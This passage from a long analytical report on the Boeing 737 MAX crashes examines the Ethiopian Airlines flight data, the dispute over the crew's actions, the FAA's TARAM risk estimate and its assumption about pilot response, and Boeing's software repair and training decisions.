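| 1:58 to 4:27 | The pilots hold the column back while the aircraft accelerates | 2.3 to 2.1 |
| Last 32 seconds | The pilots trim nose-up twice, briefly; MCAS trims nose-down and the aircraft dives | Up slightly, then down |

Both vanes read normally during the takeoff roll. Then the left one went to 74.5 degrees in three quarters of a second, while the right never exceeded 15.3. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings became wrong too, as did the pitch guidance on his display, which CAPA's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also notes in its summary of the bureau's interim findings.

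US and Ethiopian investigators still disagree about what broke the vane. The US investigators concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked it off. The Ethiopian bureau blamed an electrical fault in the aircraft. The vane has a heater to keep off ice, and the recorded state of that heater changed six seconds after the angle reading went wrong. That would fit a vane that had broken off, though an electrical fault might also affect both the heater and the reading. MCAS would have responded to the false angle in the same way in either case.

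The FAA's directive did not apply for the first 76 seconds, because it required both one of nine listed signs and a stabilizer moving on its own. The first alert the first officer called out was a caution about the anti-ice system, which was not on the list. The captain tried to engage the autopilot twice within about 15 seconds of the failure and got a warning each time. Boeing and the FAA had listed an autopilot that would not engage as one of the signs, but it engaged on a later attempt, which could have reassured a crew going through the list.

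The ordinary checklist for unreliable airspeed did apply at this stage. It has pilots switch off the autopilot and autothrottle and set the aircraft's pitch and power themselves. The crew did not do this. MCAS was inactive while the flaps were down, but the captain asked for them to be raised. Ten seconds later the autopilot disengaged, and MCAS started five seconds after that.

The Ethiopian crew responded to MCAS quickly compared with the pilots of Lion Air 610, who never used the cutout switches. The captain's first correction was too small, recovering 0.3 of the 2.5 units of trim that MCAS had removed. During the second activation he asked the first officer to trim with him, and they recovered nearly all the trim lost in that activation. Within 35 seconds of the first activation, the first officer had called for the cutout switches. The third MCAS command had no effect because the switches,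 the main step in the directive, had worked.

The stabilizer was at 4.6 units before MCAS activated and at 2.3 when the crew disconnected the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. They could have prevented this by following the advice at the end of the FAA's note and trimming for several more seconds before using the switches. But MCAS could restart five seconds after they released the trim, and they had just watched it move the stabilizer almost to its limit. Using the switches early was understandable, and the directive did not explain the consequences of doing so.

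The pilots could now move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel. Over the next two and a half minutes it did not move back toward nose-up, and drifted slightly further nose-down. High speed increases the air load on the tail and makes the wheel hard to turn, and pulling on the column adds to the load. The engines were still at about 94%, the takeoff setting. The captain's airspeed display rose from about 305 knots to 340, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and the first officer's display read 20 to 25 knots higher. A loud overspeed warning began 39 seconds after MCAS sent its last ineffective command and continued until the end of the recording.

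Endsley thought the pilots had probably lost track of their speed because they were relying on the autothrottle, which was set for 238 knots. High workload makes such a lapse more likely. This may not be the full explanation, since the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) also analyzes how the false angle-of-attack reading affected the autothrottle. The directive did not remind the crew to reduce thrust, and the captain's shaking control column was falsely warning of a stall, a situation in which pilots normally want more speed.

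About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief nose-up electric trim inputs. The NTSB infers from this that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft began its final dive. It was descending at 33,000 feet per minute near the ground, according to the official findings quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

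When the crew turned the electric trim back on, they went against their clearest instruction, which was to leave it off for the rest of the flight. But they had no approved alternative left, because the manual trim wheel was not moving the stabilizer back and they could not hold the column indefinitely. They could still have recovered by trimming nose-up with the electric motor for long enough and then switching it off again. Their two inputs were very short, and the recordings do not show why.

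### Four seconds

The directive assumed, as Boeing's certification of MCAS had, that pilots would act almost at once. Sources differ on how quickly Boeing expected them to act. Levin gives four seconds, the figure in the FAA's guidance, while KNKT and Endsley give three, and the NTSB writes only of "immediate" action.

The Ethiopian flight data show how much a pilot's reaction time mattered. MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 units in nine seconds, so a pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have lost about 1.1 units and kept the stabilizer near 3.5. The captain first corrected the trim after 12 seconds, when MCAS had already finished, and the call for the cutout switches came after 35 seconds. In Boeing's 2012 simulator test, one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Even after the Lion Air crash, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond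 correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

In September 2019 the NTSB explained why the assumption was wrong. To test a false MCAS activation in its simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column grew heavy and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty angle-of-attack vane that would cause this in a real aircraft, so the test pilots had no shaking column and no alerts about airspeed or altitude. The pilots in both accidents had to identify the stabilizer problem, which had an obvious remedy when it occurred alone, among several others.

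Boeing had concluded that crews would recognise "continuous" nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS trims in bursts. The NTSB found that the crews of the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight of 28 October each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Startle slows people further. The FAA defines it as an uncontrollable physical reflex to a sudden, intense event that violates a pilot's expectations. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after both engines lost thrust, told Congress that the effect is "real and it is huge" and interferes with analysing a crisis. The Ethiopian crew needed 35 seconds, which is within the recovery time that the North Dakota study found.

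Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, although the FAA had reason to doubt them as early as 1996, when its researchers warned that the many secondary alerts in a major failure could hide the primary one. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that nobody had a good method for estimating how likely a design was to cause human error. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alert a failure could trigger, and that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots. It also recommended cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first.

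A bulletin could at best help pilots understand the alarms, since it could not reduce their number. The list of nine signs helped only partly, because pilots had to check it against what was happening in the cockpit, which takes attention that a pilot in this situation may not have.

### The dispute over the crew

Ethiopian officials defended the pilots from the start. In April 2019 the transport minister said the pilots had repeatedly followed all the procedures, but that conflicts with electric trim having been turned back on. The Ethiopian bureau's final report, published in December 2022, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading.

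The NTSB objected that this left out the crew's role. It argued in March 2022 comments to the bureau, quoted by Aviation Week, that "appropriate crew management of the event" under the existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. The bureau did not include the comments in its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step.

France's accident investigator, the BEA, largely agreed with the Americans. It wrote that the crew's "inadequate actions" had contributed to the accident, especially before MCAS first activated, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held safety posts at Delta and Airbus, warned in the same article that focusing only on Boeing would mean missing other lessons.

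Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft, so both had something to protect. The BEA's view deserves more weight because France is home to Boeing's main competitor and had no obvious motive to shift blame away from Boeing. The flight data also support the BEA's view of the early phase of the flight, when the crew left the thrust high, kept trying to engage the autopilot and retracted the flaps with the stall warning active.

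The NTSB's 2022 comments are compatible with its 2019 report, which found fault with the assumptions about pilots. The agency did not judge the crews in 2019, as it said when it released the report. A crew could have saved the aircraft by following the procedures well, but it was unrealistic to expect nearly every crew to do so. Endsley mentions an experiment in which researchers recreated another accident involving automation, and 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. Finding fault with one crew does little to prevent another accident if most pilots would make the same error.

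Whether the fleet should have kept flying depends more on how likely crews were to recover than on whether recovery was possible. Criticism of the Ethiopian pilots is therefore also evidence against the interim instructions. These pilots had more warning than any Lion Air crew, and if they still performed poorly, the warning had not made the aircraft safe for the pilots actually flying it.

The American and French investigators also suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had not made sure its pilots were trained in Boeing's recommended measures. Bernd Kai von Hoesslin, who flew for the airline until 2019, told Bloomberg that he had often quizzed copilots about the bulletin after the Lion Air crash and that most could not answer detailed questions. The airline denied his allegations and called him a disgruntled former employee, and an informal quiz is weak evidence. But the airline had emailed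 its crews and revised its manuals, which was slightly more than the directive required, and the FAA could have ordered practice if safety depended on it.

### How far a written warning could go

The warning probably helped. The Ethiopian Airlines first officer had very little experience, yet he called for the cutout switches by name, which the more experienced pilots of Lion Air 610 never did. He might have known the old checklist well enough to do this without the bulletin, but four months of warnings and news reports are the more likely explanation.

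The instructions were weakest on what crews should do before and after using the cutout switches. Boeing and the FAA could have told crews who saw signs of a bad angle-of-attack vane to leave the flaps extended, required them to trim the aircraft back to normal before cutting power to the electric trim, and added a reminder about thrust. These points are easier to see after the Ethiopian crash, but Boeing knew in November how MCAS worked, and the Lion Air data already showed the effect of extending the flaps. Better wording would have cost no more than the $85 per aircraft that airlines were already spending.

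Simulator practice could have helped pilots more than a written notice by letting them experience the simultaneous alarms before facing them in flight. Endsley thought that people learn to handle failing automation by detecting and diagnosing the failure themselves, which is practice a notice cannot provide.

Instructions to pilots could not stop a single faulty vane from activating MCAS. Each time a vane failed that way, the aircraft's safety would depend on two pilots correctly understanding the situation within seconds. Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's directive set a deadline for ending this dependence on the pilots.

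## The FAA's estimate of the risk of another crash

To judge whether it could rely on pilots until Boeing had new software ready, the FAA needed to know how often a vane would fail and how often the crew would then lose the aircraft. Within five weeks of the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers in Seattle had estimated both. The House Transportation Committee made the result public a year later, at a hearing on 11 December 2019. According to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019), the engineers had expected about 15 more fatal crashes over the coming decades if Boeing left the software as it was.

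The FAA took its estimate of fifteen crashes as support for repairing the software while the fleet kept flying, although the number seems like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft. The decision makes more sense given what the engineers were calculating, but their answer depended heavily on a guess about pilots.

### How the method works

FAA engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) when an airliner already in service turns out to have a fault. The formulas below come from a draft revision of the *TARAM Handbook*, which the FAA released for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The edition in force in 2018 dated from 2011. According to an appendix to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), it used the same basic calculation,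 multiplying how often a fault occurs by how likely it is to end badly and how severe the outcome would be.

For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, whatever the age of the aircraft, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the frequency (F), the number of times the fault occurs per flight hour. On the 737 MAX, the fault was an angle-of-attack vane that reads too high.
2. Work out the exposure, which is the daily flying hours of each aircraft (U), times the number of days (T), times the number of aircraft (Σ). Frequency times exposure gives the expected number of faults.
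3. Estimate the conditional probability (CP), the chance that a fault leads to an accident. If several other things must also go wrong, the engineers multiply their probabilities together.
4. Estimate the deaths per accident, which is the number of people on board (EO, for "exposed occupants") times the share of them who would die (FIR, for "fatal injury ratio").

Multiplying everything gives the fleet risk:

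Expected deaths = F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR × EO

Without the last term, the result is a number of "weighted events". An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5. If the engineers also leave out the exposure, they get the risk to one person for each hour in the air:

Individual risk = F × CP × FIR

The engineers first use the fleet formula to calculate the risk over the fleet's remaining life if the FAA requires no correction, to help determine whether the fault is a safety issue. They then use it to calculate the risk until the repair, to help determine whether the aircraft can fly in the meantime.

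For the time until the repair, the FAA's guideline is 3 expected deaths, or 0.02 weighted events if the aircraft carries fewer than 150 people. These are nearly the same limit, since 3 deaths is 2% of 150. In effect, the FAA tolerates about a 2% chance of a fatal accident while it waits for a repair. To find out how long it can wait, the engineers set the expected deaths to 3 and solve for the number of days:

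3 ≈ F × U × Σ × days × CP × FIR × EO

They also forecast the risk over the next 90 days and convert it to a score on a logarithmic scale, which helps them rank the problem against others. A Corrective Action Review Board of FAA specialists then considers the results and recommends what to require.

The formula multiplies its factors, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the engineers underestimate the conditional probability by a factor of 50, they will also underestimate the expected deaths by a factor of 50.

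### The estimate of 3 December 2018

The engineers' worksheet is dated 3 December 2018, and the review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The engineers expected about 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,920.9 deaths over the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that an accident would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. Their totals work out to about 190 deaths per accident, roughly 180 on board and nine on the ground.

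The engineers also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated falsely. FAA staff explained this assumption to the committee at a briefing in December 2019.

Boeing had made its own TARAM calculation three weeks earlier, for its Safety Review Board meeting on 15 November. The House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the printed record of the December 2019 hearing, reproduces both worksheets. Boeing used 560 aircraft, its estimate of the fleet's size before the correction, and appears to have calculated 2.1 weighted events and 377.9 deaths. That is slightly more per aircraft than the FAA's result, but the FAA's total was much larger, mainly because it included thousands of aircraft that Boeing had not yet built.

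The House committee says the estimate covered 30 years, while Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, says 30 to 45. The committee's figure is better supported because it comes from the FAA's form and briefing. A 2013 Boeing presentation in the same hearing record also puts the retirement age of the company's aircraft at 30 years. The range may come from converting flight hours into years. Boeing's worksheet appears to give each aircraft a life of 100,000 flight hours, which is 30 years at about 3,300 hours a year and 45 years at about 2,200.

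Some accounts also leave it unclear whether the FAA's engineers assumed that pilots had the emergency directive of 7 November. The worksheet lists the total as "uncorrected" deaths, which in TARAM means deaths without any mandatory corrective action, and so would exclude the directive. AIN described the risk as uncorrected but added that 99 crews in 100 could comply with the directive. The House committee states that the estimate of more than 15 crashes applied even with the directive in force. This reading is more plausible, because the directive was nearly four weeks old when the engineers finished, and DeFazio, the committee's chairman, described the one in 100 as the crews who would not manage to follow it. On this reading, "uncorrected" meant that the software had not yet been repaired.

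If the one-in-100 estimate already included the benefit of the directive, the FAA could not treat the directive as a further reason to think the risk was low.

### What the board concluded and who knew

On the review board's form, the FAA recorded that fleet risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software. The worksheet appears to show a calculated value of 2.01 deaths for the interim period, compared with a guideline of 3. At 190 deaths per accident, that is about a 1% chance of a crash before the repair, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

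The FAA forecast 15 crashes if nobody ever repaired the software, but it had already decided to require a repair. It accepted only the much smaller risk of a crash in the months before the repair, and on the engineers' figures that risk was within the guideline.

At the hearing, DeFazio said the estimate far exceeded one in a billion, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure when the FAA certifies an aircraft. If each of 4,800 aircraft flies 100,000 hours, 15.4 accidents is about 32 per billion flight hours. That is about 30 times the certification limit but about a third of the FAA worksheet's limit for individual risk on aircraft already in service, which was 100 per billion.

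Some gap between these standards is reasonable, because grounding every aircraft type with a newly discovered fault would stop much of the world's flying. The FAA also tells its engineers not to use TARAM to judge an earlier certification. But the looser standard makes sense only for a short period, and only if the engineers' estimate of the risk is roughly correct.

Few people outside the Seattle office seem to have known about the estimate. DeFazio asked the FAA for a list of everyone who had received it before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Instead of answering, the agency replied that committee staff had already interviewed the people who prepared it. Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee staff that he knew of the method but was "not familiar with the details" of this analysis. He still believed his staff had used the process "the right way". He may not have known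 at the "one-off" briefing in February 2019 that the agency's engineers had calculated how often such a crash would happen again.

The FAA's account of the board meetings is also confusing. In written answers to Congress, it said the board had seen the analysis on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February. None of these is the date on the form, and the first is five days before the date of the worksheet. The engineers may have shown the board an early draft in November. The agency added that the Seattle office had recommended the emergency directive "after reviewing the available information". But the FAA had issued the directive on 7 November, three weeks before the earliest meeting. The board was therefore assessing a measure that the FAA had already taken, and the agency would have had to admit that the directive was inadequate to reverse its decision.

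### How much depended on one crew in 100

A rough calculation shows what the estimate implied for the period between the two crashes. It is an illustration, not something the FAA produced.

The engineers' estimate of 15.4 crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft is about 0.0001 crashes per aircraft per year. Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAXs between the Lion Air crash and March 2019, bringing the fleet to 387, so the fleet averaged about 310 aircraft over those months. In the 132 days between the crashes, 310 aircraft would accumulate about 112 years of service. At the estimated rate, the expected number of crashes in that time was about 0.012, or a little over a 1% chance of a crash.

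If only one crew in 100 fails to handle the fault, the fault must be 100 times as common as the crashes, which means about 1.2 false activations in the 132 days. The FAA's figures therefore implied that another 737 MAX crew would probably face the fault before the spring, and one did. The danger depended mostly on how the crew would respond. A single event is weak confirmation, but it suggests the engineers were not badly wrong about how often the vanes would fail.

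By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. DeFazio said at the hearing that even after the first accident the success rate was 50%. If one crew in two fails instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes rises from 0.012 to 0.6, and the chance of at least one crash is 45%.

| Share of crews that fail | Expected crashes in 132 days | Chance of at least one crash | Compared with the 0.02 guideline |
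|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 1% | 0.6 times |
| 1 in 10 | 0.12 | 11% | 6 times |
| 1 in 4 | 0.3 | 26% | 15 times |
| 1 in 2 | 0.6 | 45% | 30 times |

Using a fleet life of 45 years instead of 30 would lower all the expected values by a third, and the chance in the last row would be about 33%. The result depends far less on fleet life than on the assumption about crews. With a 30-year life, the risk exceeds the guideline if more than about one crew in 60 fails. The engineers assumed a failure rate not far below that, and they had almost no data to support it.

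Two flights are very weak evidence, however. The standard 95% confidence interval for one failure in two attempts runs from about 1% to 99%. The sample is also biased. The FAA was studying this fault only because an aircraft had crashed, so the sample was certain to include at least one failure. Both flights were by the same airline in the same aircraft. Other crews may have handled false activations that nobody recognised, as nearly happened after the incomplete log entry of 28 October.

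The two crews also differed from those who would face the fault next. Neither had read the directive, so later crews could be expected to do better. But the crew that survived had the help of a third pilot and knew that the vane was new, and most later crews would have neither advantage.

One in two is therefore a poor estimate of how often crews would fail, but the evidence for one in 100 was no better. In the 2025 draft of its handbook, the FAA tells engineers to assume that a fault will keep causing accidents at the rate already demonstrated, unless circumstances indicate otherwise. The directive was a reason to expect a lower rate. But if half of all crews failed without it, this revision to a manual would have had to reduce failures about thirtyfold to bring the risk within the guideline, which is a lot to expect. Boeing's 2012 simulator test, in which one test pilot was slow to respond,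 would have been useful evidence, but the FAA apparently did not have the result.

When the crew failure rate is this uncertain, calculating with only the lowest plausible rate is a mistake. Suppose someone in December 2018 thought it equally likely that one crew in 100, one in 10 or one in two would fail. The average chance of a crash over the 132 days would then be about 19%, nearly all of it from the two higher rates. For the risk to stay within the guideline, that person would have to be almost certain that the failure rate was close to one in 100.

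Averaging over the plausible values keeps the estimate from depending on one optimistic value, without assuming the worst. The FAA's concern about overestimating risk is reasonable. Its draft handbook warns engineers not to use deliberately conservative estimates, because exaggerating one risk can divert limited staff and money from another. If the agency assumed the worst after every accident, it would ground many safe aircraft.

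### The draft of 12 March 2019

Two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, an FAA engineer drafted another risk analysis, with a very different result. It put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general quoted in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An FAA official noted at the time that this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, and that the agency had only "a matter of days" to put a fix in place.

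These figures agree with each other and with the handbook's guideline. Thirteen times 0.02 is 0.26 expected accidents, which gives a 23% chance of at least one. Over 387 aircraft and 60 days, that is a rate per aircraft almost 40 times what the engineers had estimated in December. Raising the share of failing crews from one in 100 to about four in 10 would produce the same increase, though the engineer may have changed other inputs too.

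The engineer never finished the analysis. FAA managers did not review it because they lacked detailed flight data, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. The Independent reported that some engineers in Seattle had also recommended grounding the aircraft.

The managers' objection was reasonable, since investigators had not yet established that the two crashes had the same cause. If the causes were different, the draft greatly overstated the risk. But the December estimate had also lacked data on its most important input, and the board still used it to support continued flying. The FAA was more willing to act on a guess about pilots when the guess favoured keeping the aircraft in service.

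### The FAA's defence

Dickson, who later headed the FAA, defended the December decision in his testimony and written answers. He wrote that TARAM helps the review board but is not the agency's only decision-making tool. The FAA had issued its directive and chosen a permanent design change before the engineers finished their calculation. Aerospace America reported from the hearing that the agency had considered the directive sufficient for the time being. On this view, the estimate confirmed that the FAA was right to seek a software repair and that the directive made it safe to wait for one.

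The estimate of 15 expected crashes was overwhelming evidence that Boeing had to change the software. But the engineers found the interim risk acceptable because they assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond properly with the directive in force, so it is circular to use that finding as evidence that the directive worked.

Dickson's experience may help explain why the assumption seemed reasonable within the FAA. He is a former airline pilot and told the committee that he had once had a runaway stabilizer. He described the usual response and added that "there is plenty of time". That may be true of the failure he had in mind, but in the December estimate, as DeFazio described it, a crew had only ten seconds to react to MCAS.

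Dickson also objected to any suggestion that the FAA considers some number of accidents acceptable. That objection is hard to maintain given the agency's own guideline of 3 expected deaths. The guideline is defensible, because an aircraft with a known fault always carries some risk until it is repaired, and a stated limit is better than an unstated one. The agency could have told the public in December that it was accepting about a 1% chance of another crash. Pilots' unions, airlines and foreign regulators would all have had reason to question where that figure came from.

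### Two reviews of the method

Congress ordered an independent study of TARAM, and the National Academies published it in 2022, with 13 recommendations for the FAA to carry out within 6 to 18 months, according to FLYING. The committee supported the basic idea of a systematic risk assessment and called TARAM an "initial attempt" at one. The committee wanted better input data and more systematic modelling of the chain of events from a fault to an accident.

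The National Academies' most relevant criticism for the MAX was that neither the 2011 handbook nor the FAA order that governs the process explained how officials should account for uncertainty in the results. The committee wanted engineers to report a range, such as a confidence interval, along with their best estimate. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* also drew attention to the subjective judgments behind TARAM's very precise numbers. For example, the engineers reported an estimate of 2,920.9 deaths, although one of the numbers they had multiplied to get it could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

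Showing the board a range instead of a single estimate would probably have changed the discussion in Seattle. A board that sees 2.01 expected deaths against a limit of 3 can reasonably approve continued flying. If it had seen that the true figure might be anywhere from 2 to 100, it would have had to ask what was known about how pilots would respond, and whether anyone could quickly find out more. Boeing had simulators, and a few days of tests with ordinary airline crews and the full set of alarms would have produced better evidence than the engineers had.

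In an April 2023 report, the inspector general likewise found that the FAA "lacks quantifiable human factors data", such as measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to the summary AVweb quoted. The inspector general also found that FAA engineers did not all receive the same guidance or training in risk assessment, so the agency might not handle similar cases consistently.

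The FAA's decisions after the second crash "aligned with its typical processes", CNN (2023) reported, but the inspector general considered those processes outdated. This is more serious than a breach of the rules would have been, because officials who followed the same processes after another accident could make the same mistake. The inspector general made seven recommendations, including that the FAA revise the TARAM handbook and document how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a plane. The agency agreed to all of them, according to HSToday.

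The FAA's 2025 draft handbook addresses part of this criticism. It recommends that engineers repeat a calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain, the outcome would be severe, or the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. The inputs to vary include human reliability. The MAX estimate would have met all three conditions, the last one narrowly, since 2.01 is just over two-thirds of 3. If the engineers had assumed that one crew in 50 would fail instead of one in 100, they would have calculated about 4 expected deaths, which is above the guideline.

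## The software repair and the growing fleet

The FAA's estimate of about 2 deaths before the software repair depended on the repair date. A late repair or a larger fleet would raise the risk even if the engineers' assumptions about pilots were correct. The repair ran late from the start, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the old software.

### A repair that always seemed close

On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the MCAS changes would be final in "maybe six weeks-ish", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. That would have been early January. NBC26's *Software fix to Boeing 737 Max 8 planes delayed*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also gives early January as the original due date. The FAA planned for July 2019. The dates differ partly because the Boeing official meant finishing the changes, while the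 FAA still had to approve them and airlines had to install them.

Insurance Journal (2020), citing the inspector general's timeline, reported that by the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash Boeing's target date for the software repair was 12 April. In late March, Boeing expected to make its final submission to the FAA within days (Gates, Miletich and Baker, 2019, *Early fix for 737 MAX 8 was in FAA's hands*). WHDH's *FAA expects Boeing update for troubled jet in coming weeks* reported that Boeing missed that date too, and that the FAA said the company needed more time to make sure it had found every problem. The agency was still waiting in mid-May (Levin and Johnsson, 2019, *Boeing Will No Longer Fly Solo on Oversight of the 737 Max*). The FAA approved the finished design on 17 November 2020, 103 weeks after the six-week estimate was made.

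The much closer scrutiny after the second crash accounts for a large part of that delay. But 15 weeks had already passed when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the FAA had tested only prototypes and early versions by then.

Flying in the meantime was easier to justify because the repair was expected soon. If the FAA's 2.01 expected deaths covered the 240 days from the date of its worksheet to the end of July 2019, the total would have reached the guideline of 3 in late November 2019 at the same daily rate. It would have reached about 6 if the fleet had flown with the old software until November 2020. These totals hold even if only one crew in 100 would fail.

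A short wait for the repair also reduces the cost of a grounding, so it is a weaker reason than it seems for calling a grounding disproportionate. If the repair really was six weeks away, airlines would have lost six weeks of flying. Some effects of a grounding, such as rearranged schedules and lost confidence in the aircraft, don't depend on its length, but the daily risk of flying and most of the daily cost of a grounding would both end when the repair arrived.

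Committee staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether the agency had decided the changes could wait. "Yes, we did," he answered. When the work fell behind schedule, the FAA accepted the delay because its experts and Boeing saw no imminent safety threat, according to the Journal's source. Each time, officials only had to accept a few more weeks or months, and they never had to decide whether the fleet should fly for two years relying on a bulletin.

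### What Boeing changed

The FAA's final directive of November 2020 described the new flight-control software as a complete replacement for the old. MCAS now needs data from both angle-of-attack vanes. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. With only two vanes, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't easily tell which vane is wrong, so switching MCAS off is the cautious choice.

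The angle-of-attack vanes differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and about 60 degrees on the Ethiopian flight. On both flights the disagreement began well before the crew retracted the flaps, so the new software, had it been installed, should have switched MCAS off before it could move the stabilizer.

Two other changes limit what MCAS can do if both vanes read too high at the same time. MCAS can activate only once each time it senses a high angle, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots can no longer control the nose with the column alone. Boeing had already used similar limits in the version of MCAS on its KC-46 tanker.

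Boeing had planned these three changes before the second crash. Its officials mentioned the single activation at the November union meeting. The day after the Ethiopian crash, Boeing announced that it had been working on an update for several months. The update would use angle-of-attack "inputs", limit trim after a false reading and preserve the pilots' control through the column. The announcement was vague about how the software would use the two vanes, but Boeing had already introduced angle-of-attack errors in a test flight on 7 February.

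Other parts of the repair came later. In the original design, a fault inside the flight control computer running MCAS could move the stabilizer even if both vanes worked. In 2019 the FAA identified a potential flaw in how the aircraft responded when a flight computer failed, according to HeraldNet's *FAA has no timeline for lifting grounding of Boeing's 737 Max*. In the approved design, both computers run together and monitor each other.

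| Part of the aircraft | Before | After the repair | When Boeing planned the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | One vane | Both vanes, with MCAS off if they disagree | Before the second crash |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stays high | One per high-angle event | Before the second crash |
| Power of MCAS | Could overcome a full pull on the column | Column alone is enough to keep control | Before the second crash |
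| Flight control computers | One in command | Two, checking each other | During the grounding |
| Stabilizer wiring | Some bundles too close together | Separated | During the grounding |
| Pilot training | No training on MCAS | Ground and simulator training | During the grounding |

Some commenters on the FAA's proposal, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, objected that MCAS could now stop working after a single failure. The FAA replied that this was acceptable because the 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. In normal flight, the aircraft should never reach an angle steep enough to need it.

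That answer suggests that disabling MCAS until the redesign was ready would have removed the danger in 2018. On 17 December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that a flight test had confirmed that losing MCAS was a "minor" failure in the normal range of flight, according to slides in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record.

Removing MCAS would have faced obstacles. The FAA would have had to exempt aircraft flying without it from its rules on control forces. An earlier Boeing hazard table graded the loss of MCAS as "Major" in more extreme manoeuvres, and even software that only removes a function needs testing. Still, removal would have replaced a weakness that a single bad vane could trigger on any flight with one that airline pilots should almost never encounter.

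### Three letters about training

Boeing and the FAA also had to settle what pilots needed to learn about the new software. On 13 December 2018, the chair of the FAA board that sets minimum training for the 737 MAX asked Boeing for a proposal. On 30 January 2019, Boeing proposed Level A training, the lightest grade, in which pilots only read material. Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid simulator training.

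Three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its original reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were still valid. It said the MCAS differences between the MAX and the previous 737 did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". It suggested training mainly because airlines had been asking about the system. Ten weeks earlier, Boeing's own safety board had called repeated MCAS activation a safety issue.

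The FAA replied on 1 March. The reply took 30 days by the dates House staff gave, although they wrote that it came "two days later". The exchange of three letters took 11 weeks.

The board's chair doubted that Level A was enough, because it is meant only for changes that leave a flight safe even if pilots never read the material or forget it. The chair also reminded Boeing that it had originally presented MCAS as operating "way" outside normal flight. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators in Miami on 13 March, but warned that Boeing was proceeding "at risk", apparently meaning that it might have to start again with heavier training. The FAA had agreed only to test Level A, although the House report describes this as accepting it. The FAA grounded the fleet on the day set for the test.

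Boeing's proposal was easier to defend for the repaired aircraft than for the existing one, because a single faulty angle-of-attack vane would no longer activate MCAS. But the letters covered only training for the new software. Pilots were still flying with the old version, and the only preparation required of them was reading a revised manual. By the chair's definition, reading was not enough for these pilots, because their safety depended on remembering what they had read.

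The FAA later gathered the kind of evidence it had lacked. According to its timeline, it tested workload with crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico during one week in December 2019. In September 2020, regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the new procedures and training with airline pilots of varied experience. They concluded that airline pilots needed special training to fly the 737 MAX, including time in a full flight simulator.

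### Did the government shutdown delay the repair?

A dispute over funding for a border wall closed much of the US government for 35 days from 22 December 2018. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that the shutdown delayed the software by five weeks. Reporting from the time makes some disruption plausible. Fortune (2019) reported that by 10 January the shutdown had halted work on certifying new aircraft, and the FAA had only begun to recall a few of its 3,000 safety inspectors.

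Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, denied that the shutdown had delayed the repair, according to *Boeing's safety update to 737 Max was reportedly delayed* (Derysh, 2019). He had an interest in saying so, but other evidence also points to causes besides the shutdown. The Journal reported that Boeing and the FAA had disagreed about technical questions and how extensive the changes should be.

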